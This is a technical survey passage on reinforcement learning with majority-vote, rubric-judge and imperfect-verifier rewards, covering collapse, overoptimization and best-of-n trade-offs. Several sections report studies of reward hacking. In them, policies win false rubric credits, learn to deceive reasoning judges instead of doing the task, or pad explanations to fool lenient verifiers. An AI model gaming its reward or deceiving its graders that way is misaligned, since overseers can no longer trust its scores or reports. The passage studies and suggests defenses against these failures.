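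Collapse is less likely with small datasets. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't lead to collapse within 600 steps, whereas training on 512 or more did. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set soon gives the same answer every time it is sampled on a given question. All the advantages are then zero, so learning stops. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still vary, and giving one answer to every question eventually becomes the easiest way to make them match. This may be why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, looked so stable.

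Training on a small set of problems does not guarantee improvement, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where almost all of its majority-vote labels were wrong. Agreement among its answers approached 100% and its accuracy fell to zero. On 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, TTRL reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

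### How correct answers disappear

A model can lose correct answers long before its average accuracy falls. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer in the 64-answer example, while the other answers stay in the same proportion to one another.

| | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most frequent wrong answer | 19% | 88% | 99.6% |
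| Probability of the correct answer | 16% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| Chance that 64 samples contain the correct answer | nearly 100% | 77% | 5% |

When an answer key sets the reward, a single correct answer late in training could still start a recovery because it would get a large advantage, but a majority vote penalizes that answer because it disagrees with the majority.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training with three models and two tests. The models could solve 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve at all at the start, and they got worse at 21.6%. The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the problems and Qwen3-4B at 0.8%.

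The Llama model's reported accuracy on MATH-500 nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of the losses must have been partial or have come after the checkpoint that scored 52.1%. The 0.7% figure also leaves out problems that the model went from solving occasionally to solving frequently.

Lin and colleagues found an early sign of trouble in the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate was high while the model's samples were still split between right and wrong answers, and it fell once one or the other dominated. For the Llama model on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it fell. Accuracy dropped visibly only later. The flip rate also falls when the model settles on correct answers, so a fall doesn't show whether the dominant answers are right or wrong.

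### Why more votes are not enough

Wang, Wang and colleagues divide a vote's errors into two kinds. Bias means that the model's most probable answer is wrong. Sampling variation means that a limited number of samples happens to produce a different winner. Take a question with two possible answers:

| Probability of the correct answer | Vote wrong with 15 samples | Vote wrong with 65 samples |
|---|---|---|
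| 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 40% | 79% | 95% |

Taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be right when the model's most likely answer is correct, and more likely to be wrong when it isn't. With two possible answers, if the model gives the correct one with probability $\rho > 1/2$, the chance that the majority of $m$ samples is wrong is at most $e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$. In general, the model's answers alone can't show whether its most likely answer is correct, because strong agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as strong agreement on a right one.

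Training for coverage doesn't solve this problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* and similar methods preserve rare answers that a verifier has marked as correct. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) applied a pass@k objective to TTRL and recovered only part of the coverage lost by training on votes. Labels are least reliable where the model's answers agree least, so giving those cases extra weight reinforces more errors.

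### Repairs that use only the model

Some fixes make better use of the model's own samples. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of the problems in the DAPO dataset that had the largest majorities. This delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to what training on the whole dataset with true labels achieved. Lin and colleagues reduce the rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, give small rewards to common minority answers, and skip some updates on problems that were once contested but now look settled. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.5% on four tests, compared with 42.3% with TTRL. Wang, Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close, which addresses sampling variation but not bias.

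Other methods use signs of correctness that a simple count misses. In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) reward every common answer according to its frequency and the model's certainty about its tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 44.2% on five tests with this method, compared with 41.5% with TTRL. In *CoRE*, Mehrish (2026) also compares the reasoning behind the answers. Across 42 combinations of model and test, this raised accuracy by 21.7 points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Such signs could favor a correct answer with 10 votes over a wrong one with 12, but only if the model tends to be more certain or more coherent when it is right.

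A model can also judge its own solutions. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues have it compare one solution for each candidate answer and choose the most plausible. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than with TTRL. In a study by He and colleagues, models checked their own solutions to Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, which takes only arithmetic to check. Reward accuracy dipped after about 200 steps as the model began to exploit its own checks, but then recovered, and performance kept improving. Neither method uses outside information, so both depend on the model being better at judging than at answering.

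### Repairs that bring in outside information

The outside help that takes the least effort to provide is a small set of questions with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Stopping there preserves the early gains but doesn't correct any of the majority-vote labels.

Wang, Lu and colleagues obtain true labels for 20% of the training samples. They train two small classifiers to predict which votes are wrong and which corrections would change the update most. The model trains only on the corrected questions and those where the vote looks reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets outside information by running code, and gives more weight in the vote to solutions that the results support. Its improvement over TTRL is larger on harder problems.

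*Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) replaces the majority vote with rewards from answer keys, unit tests or a small verifier model. The method trains the model on problems similar to the test questions, chosen from a collection of about 265,000. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 23.3% to 41.7%, and its pass@8 from 40% to 62%. Training on randomly chosen problems from the same collection raised accuracy to 38.3%, so most of the gain came from having checked answers rather than from choosing similar problems. The researchers also calculated a substantial lower bound on the part of the improvement that isn't due to format.

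Shen and colleagues use a limited set of labelled questions to train a second model, which checks the majority answer during training. If it rejects that answer, it checks the runner-up, and if it rejects both, the question produces no update. On 92,160 answers to MATH-500 problems, this removed 73% of the rewards for wrong answers, although it also withheld more rewards from correct ones. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on AMC problems, using a checker of its own size closed 12% of the gap between training on votes and training on true answers, while using a checker with 4 billion parameters closed 38.5%.

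## Whether a model can outgrow a rubric judge

Majority voting works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Two good replies to a medical question rarely match, so developers have a judge model score them against a rubric instead. Because such questions have no answer key, "exceed" has to be defined differently for them.

### Writing better answers than the judge

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write better answers than its judge could write, because judging is often easier than writing. The model might also make improvements that the judge doesn't recognise, such as a correct point that the judge marks as an error, but training can't directly teach these because they earn no extra reward. In both cases, only human experts or a better judge can confirm the improvement.

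The rubric's author and the judge set separate limits. If the author forgets a dangerous drug interaction, even a perfect judge won't reward the model for mentioning it. If the rubric includes the interaction, a weak judge may still give credit for any mention of side effects.

A good rubric can let a model outgrow a judge no better than itself. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Another model had turned each of a set of published papers into a research goal and a ten-item rubric. The model being trained saw only the goal, and the judge graded its plan with the rubric. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the study, preferred the trained model's plan to the starting model's for 70% of the goals. The trained model had therefore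 become a better planner than its judge. But much of the new information probably came from the rubrics, because they contained lessons that the papers' authors had learned by doing the research, and the experts approved 84% of the rubric items.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, varied the criteria and the judge separately. They trained Command R7B, a small model, to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". The judge marked each answer against a checklist, and the reward was the share of items it marked as met. The researchers tested the results on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, so they could measure success without relying on a judge. The starting model scored 73.9%. These are the scores after 200 training steps:

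| Source of the checklist | Judge with 20 billion parameters | Judge with 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true list of instructions | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Replacing the smaller judge with the larger one added almost 6 points when the checklist was poor, but less than 1 point when it was exact. Training with the checking program reached 87.2%, only slightly better than training with the smaller judge and an exact checklist. But a judge can be too weak. When the starting model judged answers against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the trained model scored 73.8%, no better than before training. Goel and colleagues' model did improve with a copy of itself as judge, perhaps because the model was larger and its rubrics contained information that the prompts did not.

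### A small judge against a large teacher

Reinforcement learning with the 20-billion-parameter judge, using DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 500 training steps, raised the model's IFEval score to 84.2%. Dash and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting model on answers written by the 120-billion-parameter model, and it scored only 81.9%. On MATH500, reinforcement learning raised the score from 87.6% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 83.6%. The model therefore improved more on both benchmarks with a small judge's feedback than with a much larger model's answers, but this doesn't establish that it followed instructions better than its judge could.

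A modest judge was enough partly because its task was divided into small questions. If a checklist has $K$ items and the judge's errors on them are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most $1/(4K)$. The 20-billion-parameter judge was also better at small questions. It accepted 87% of the checklist items that an answer met and 28% of those that the answer didn't meet. When it judged whole answers, it accepted 48% of the correct ones and 34% of the wrong ones. With this judge, training on whole-answer verdicts reached 80.8%, 3.4 points less than training with a checklist. With the larger judge, whole-answer verdicts did slightly better than the checklist.

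Checklists introduce their own bias, because an answer that meets two of three requirements gets two thirds of the reward even though it fails the task. Averaging over more items doesn't remove this bias.

The judge also has to stay separate from the model in training. When Dash and colleagues used the model being trained as its own judge, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The model could raise its reward by judging more leniently, and it eventually approved almost everything. Adding labelled judging examples and a penalty for approving rubric items in failed answers prevented this collapse, but the best such run reached only 77.0% after 100 steps.

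### How good a judge has to be

Plesner and colleagues compared judges on tasks that have no program to check the answers. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and PRBench, which covers legal and financial questions. They screened 52 judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained models, and the researchers averaged their scores to serve as the reference. These three judges all agreed on 81.5% of the criteria in a sample, so the reference is somewhat uncertain.

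The table shows results for some of the judges on the hard HealthBench tasks, where 1 is a perfect score. F1 measures how well a judge's verdicts agree with those of the reference judges on a fixed set of answers.

| Training judge | F1 | 8B model | 4B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
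| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Cheap judges often did well. Across all the tasks, 8B models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge for each task. The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so the comparison favors it. Choosing the cheapest judge with an accuracy of at least 80% lowered scores by 2.7 points on average, but by 6.2 points on the full HealthBench mix, where more than half of the possible improvement was lost. On a sample of HealthBench tasks, grading cost about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Plesner and colleagues did not train a model with any of the three reference judges, so a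 better judge than those in the table might have produced a better model. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports similar results from a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a frontier model.

Low agreement with the reference judges was a warning sign for LFM2 24B, but agreement didn't reliably rank the judges. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B had the same F1, yet the 8B model's score fell by half when trained with Qwen3 8B as the judge and more than doubled with Gemma 4 26B. The two judges' values of Youden's $J$, estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, are also close, at roughly 0.55 and 0.58. On the full HealthBench mix, the 8B model's score fell from 0.33 to 0.11 after it was trained with itself as the judge. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, because the 4B and 1.7B models also fell below their starting scores when trained with the same judge. Plesner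 and colleagues could not identify the cause.

F1 may be a poor guide because a judge that is equally lenient towards all answers to a prompt can have a lower F1 without affecting GRPO. F1 also counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights some much more heavily than others. Finally, the researchers measured F1 on answers written before training, and a judge may be less reliable on the answers that training produces.

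The PRBench runs showed signs of such a change. With every judge, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to almost 5,000, and the length limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether the longer answers were more complete or only looked better to the judges.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Before rubric rewards became common, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimizing a model too far against an imperfect judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against them.

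The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. The researchers call this overoptimization. They described the gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the starting one. Their formulas for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

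with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Setting the derivative of the reinforcement learning formula to zero puts its peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the score returns to its starting level about 2.7 times further out.

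Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so a better judge allowed more improvement before the decline. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak gold score.

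Independent random errors can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. When the judge's score rises by one point, the expected true quality rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so the true score lags behind the apparent score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline in the true score requires a different kind of noise or another cause, such as errors that the policy learns to exploit.

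The data used to train the judge also limits the possible improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model of the problem, the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Increasing $2pM$ from 1,000 to 1 million raises the data limit only from $3.7\sigma$ to $5.3\sigma$. The proof assumes that the answers' qualities are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real judge could do better because it can generalize from one answer to another. Even so, the predicted square-root shape closely fitted experiments with judges of up to 4 billion parameters,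 though these used best-of-n and direct reweighting, not reinforcement learning.

### Reward hacking with rubrics

Breaking quality into explicit criteria doesn't prevent overoptimization. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields. The panel's agreement with human graders was within the range of agreement between human graders.

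Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Incorrect share of new credits, medicine | Incorrect share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

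Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. A judge's average error rate can therefore be much lower than its error rate on the behaviour that training reinforces. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise of about 25 points from 39%, so the problem wasn't specific to a small policy.

The policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, whose rubrics played no part in its training. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end and reached 0.316. Plesner and colleagues' cheap judges may have looked safer partly because their runs ended before a decline could begin. Their HealthBench runs processed about 12,000 prompts, counting repeats, while Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs processed about 63,000.

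The judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion required a drug's name and dose, a judge might give full credit for the name alone. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training.

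A strong judge didn't solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

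About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it might mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench also puts 76% of its weight on things that should be present, so a rising score doesn't rule out a decline in overall quality.

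Even a high score from a stronger judge can't establish that a model has outgrown its training judge unless someone also checks the answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small judges on verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train other models. When the judges gave a score immediately, the models' scores from those judges rose while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell, as usually happens. Judges that reasoned first produced models that GPT-OSS-120B rated very highly, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing the tasks. The same deception worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the creative writing of one 8-billion-parameter model, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

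### An experiment with exact true scores

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a task where a program can score explanations exactly. In the task, access rules like those that decide whether a software agent may use a tool either allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool's target, and a language model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set that the model cites.

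The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using either the exact verifier or one of seven degraded versions. Before this training, the model's true score on unseen rules was 0.731. The table shows one run per verifier, at the middle of three noise levels.

| What the verifier did | Its average score at the end of training | True score after training | Steps with no update |
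|---|---|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0.932 | 0.838 | 11 |
| Checked only that the cited features were enough | 1.000 | 0.667 | 68 |
| Measured recall but not precision | 1.000 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checked only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Confused some similar features | 0.961 | 0.844 | 9 |
| Used rules with one rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 | 16 |
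| Had a language model read the explanation | 1.000 | 0.865 | 26 |

The model learned to exploit the two verifiers that did not penalise extra features, citing more features to raise its score. In one case, it cited eight when three determined the decision. Both verifiers scored such lists highly because a long enough list is almost certain to include the real reasons.

Checking only the decision failed in a different way. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually got the same reward, and the model received no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps. Its true score ended slightly below where it started, although it got full marks from the verifier.

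The verifier with a missing rule is the clearest case of a model doing better than its reward indicated. In one run, the verifier's average score for the model's explanations ended at 0.619, but their true score rose to 0.875. In a second run, the figures were 0.458 and 0.840. The verifier scored many good explanations too low, but it usually still gave better explanations higher scores than worse ones, and GRPO depends mainly on that order. Both models did about as well as those trained with exact rewards, which scored 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. Because the gap comes from the verifier scoring too low, it doesn't show that either model learned anything the verifier couldn't reward.

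Random misreading did more harm than one would expect if the errors simply averaged out. At a 5% error rate per feature, the true score rose to 0.821, but at 15% and 30% it ended below its starting point. With ten features, a 15% rate produces at least one misreading in about 80% of explanations. Longer training might have averaged out more of the noise, but 150 steps were not enough.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The verifier that checked only the decision had an error of 50%, the same as chance. The one that checked whether the features were enough had an error of 21%, and the language-model judge had 9%. When the same amount of selection error reached the updates, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

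Repeating the experiment with different software and models confirmed the direction of these results but not their size. The verifier that checked only whether the features were enough did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and did one narrow task, so the exact figures may not apply to medical or legal answers.

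### When a weaker judge is enough

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models exploit a judge's "optimism about a behaviour the policy can reach". A weaker judge can therefore be good enough if it usually ranks better answers above worse ones and its errors don't reward bad behaviour that the model can find. Whether the model can find such behaviour depends on the model and the length of training as well as on the judge.

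If a judge overrates answers padded with irrelevant facts and 5% of the model's answers are padded, about a third of groups of eight answers contain at least one padded answer, and training soon reinforces the padding. If the judge has a weakness that only one answer in 10 million would trigger, a run with 96,000 answers, such as one of Plesner and colleagues' HealthBench runs, has about a 1% chance of producing such an answer. That estimate assumes the behaviour stays rare, but training on other answers may make it more common.

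A more capable model can also exploit a weakness that a less capable one can't. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat experiments, the verifier that ignored padding barely harmed a Phi model that started with a score of 0.672. After more fine-tuning raised the starting score to 0.764, training with the same verifier made the model's final score 0.087 lower than training with exact rewards did. A judge that worked well for one model may therefore be unsafe for its successor.

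Developers can reduce the risk by changing the reward so that the easiest exploits no longer raise the score. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to rewards that measure only recall, and preferring strict verifiers to lenient ones. In a medical rubric, adding a precision term would mean subtracting points for false or irrelevant claims. Goel and colleagues limited the length of the final plan because their early runs had produced much longer ones. But if a judge is so strict that it rejects every answer in a group, the model learns nothing from that group.

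Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no stronger judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probability that the model gives those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so they didn't show when to stop. But this method measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

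## Whether training beats sampling more and choosing

Instead of training with a verifier, developers can sample several answers to each question from the base model and keep one that the verifier accepts. If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's good answers more frequent, the trained model's only advantage over this procedure is that it needs fewer samples.

### What one trained sample is worth

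Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability $p$, and a perfect verifier finds a correct answer whenever the samples include one. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. To match a trained model that succeeds with probability $a$ on one sample, the base model needs

$$n^*=\frac{\log(1-a)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. This number is the exchange rate. For $p=0.2$ and $a=0.7$ it is about 5.4, since five samples succeed 67% of the time and six succeed 74% of the time. If $p$ were 0.01, matching the same trained model would take 120 samples.

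Choosing among $n$ samples also moves the distribution of answers away from the base model's. A common formula puts the KL divergence at $\log n-(n-1)/n$, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this is only an upper bound. With $p=0.2$, $n=6$ and a perfect verifier, selection makes every correct answer 3.7 times as likely and every wrong answer about a third as likely. The divergence is 0.67, and the bound is 0.96. The resulting distribution is exactly the ideal reweighting derived earlier, with $\beta$ at about 0.41. A model that reached the optimum of that objective would therefore produce the same distribution of answers with one sample as the base model does with six samples and a perfect verifier.

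On a single problem, the exchange rate between trained and base samples doesn't depend on how many samples the trained model gets, so two trained samples are worth 10.8 base samples. A benchmark mixes problems with different rates. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) fits the curve $N_{\text{base}}\approx\alpha N_{\text{RL}}^{\beta}$ to models from the SimpleRL-Zoo project and finds that the exponent $\beta$ differs between benchmarks. The paper interprets much of the gain as a change in sampling efficiency.

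In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a version trained by reinforcement learning to follow prompts more exactly. Over 398 new prompts, one image from the trained model did as well as the best of about 7.5 from the base model, chosen by a perfect picker. The rate varied widely with the type of prompt. It was about 4 for the four fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. For the rest, even 32 base images weren't enough. With 128 attempts at each of the harder prompts, the trained model solved 20 that the base model missed, and missed 3 that the base model solved. The base model solved half of those 20 when given 1,024 attempts.

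### When training pays for itself

Training uses a fixed amount of compute, while extra sampling uses more compute on every question. Dividing the compute used for training by the compute saved per question gives the number of questions after which training uses less in total.

Tajwar and colleagues' runs with Qwen3, described earlier, sampled about 4.1 million answers. If the updates took as much compute as the sampling, training used as much compute as generating 8.2 million answers. Replacing 5.4 samples with one saves 4.4 per question, so a run of that size would save as much compute as it used after about 1.9 million questions. The saving is smaller if training makes answers longer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a model whose answers to AIME problems averaged 6,504 tokens, twice as many as its base model's. If training doubled the length of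 answers in the Qwen3 example, recovering the compute would take 2.4 million questions.

Smaller training runs break even sooner. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of training would break even after about 134,000 prompts, compared with drawing 16 images for each prompt. *ML-Agent* (2025) applies the same calculation to an agent for machine-learning engineering. Preparing the agent cost $323, including $29 for reinforcement learning, and a few thousand runs were typically enough to recover the full cost. However, that comparison was with more expensive prompted agents, not with best-of-n.

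### Choosing without a perfect verifier

A programmer can run tests on new code, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. When there is no such check and the answer isn't already known, developers have to choose among samples by a vote or with an imperfect selector, such as a reward model.

Take the grader from the earlier example, which accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If best-of-n returns a random accepted answer, its accuracy with many samples approaches

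$$\frac{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}{p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For $p=0.2$ this is 30%, however many samples one draws. Five rounds of training with the same grader would raise accuracy to 80% if the grader's errors were independent between rounds. Best-of-n could do equally well by grading every sample five times and keeping only those that pass every time. About 1 in 24 would. So training beats simple selection here because it grades repeatedly. If the grader always made the same mistakes, both methods would stop at 30%, unless training on other questions helped.

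Bhatnagar's results show how much the comparison depends on the selector. When a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images from the base model, its picks were 9.3 points less accurate than single images from the trained model, counting an image as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it. Human checks found smaller gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points. The automatic judge that resembled the training reward overstated the trained model's lead, while the one that resembled the selector showed almost no lead.

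Voting needs no selector, but it fails when the right answer is present and outnumbered. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found this with factual questions that models had to answer without reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 21.4% to 34.1%. The researchers had removed test questions about facts that appeared in training. One or two samples from the trained models were often as likely to include a right answer (pass@k) as 16 or 32 from the starting models. Yet voting over 32 samples from the starting models gave only marginal gains, because the right answers among them were rarely the most frequent.

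Training with true labels can change which answer a model gives most often. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), it raised accuracy by 33 points within 20 steps on 121 held-out problems where the base model's most frequent answer was wrong. Adding more votes can't correct that kind of mistake. Weighting votes by the model's confidence is no substitute for training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

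### Training as stored search

If a search gives better answers than a single sample, a developer can run the search during training and teach the model to produce its results directly. This is called amortised inference, and it replaces many repeated computations with one large one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse a model that has no outside verifier and scores answers by the probability it gives them. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable, so the model may rarely produce the answer it scores highest. They define sharpening as training that moves probability onto this answer. One method samples many answers per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the most probable one. Another uses reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward.

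The main condition is that the base model already gives the target answer often enough. If $y^*(x)$ is the most probable answer to prompt $x$, the coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose this answer has a probability of 1 in 10 on half of the prompts and 1 in 10,000 on the other half. The coefficient is then 5,005, almost entirely because of the second half. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient, apart from logarithmic factors. Reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by exploring deliberately, but only if the set of possible models has enough structure that one answer gives information about others. The need for such structure is the theoretical counterpart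 of the earlier disagreement about whether learning carries over between problems.

Partial sharpening is enough, because choosing the most likely token at every step always produces the target answer once that answer's probability is above one half. In experiments, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat choosing token by token, and fine-tuning on those picks kept a significant part of the benefit.

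According to the theory, sharpening produces the most probable answer, which may not be correct. Reinforcement learning with an answer key adds outside information about which answers are correct, so its results can differ from those of sharpening alone.

### Sampling from a power of the base model

If the reward is the base model's log-probability, the optimum derived earlier becomes $\pi_0^{\,1+1/\beta}$, normalized. Setting $\beta=1/3$ gives the fourth power of the base model's distribution. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to sample from this distribution directly, without training.

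Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin with opening A, which has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single solution, or opening B, which has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three solutions, each with an overall probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 1/4, the openings are weighted by $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so the model picks B 84% of the time. If the probabilities of whole answers are raised to the fourth power instead, the weights are $0.4^4$ for A and $3\times0.2^4$ for B, so A is picked 84% of the time because it leads to the most probable complete solution.

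Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens.
2. Choose a random point in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept or reject the new version at random, with better odds if the base model gives it a higher probability. The rule also corrects for how likely each version was to come up as a proposal.
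4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

The table compares the results with those of the base model and of versions trained by GRPO on the MATH training set. All figures are percentages for one final answer.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
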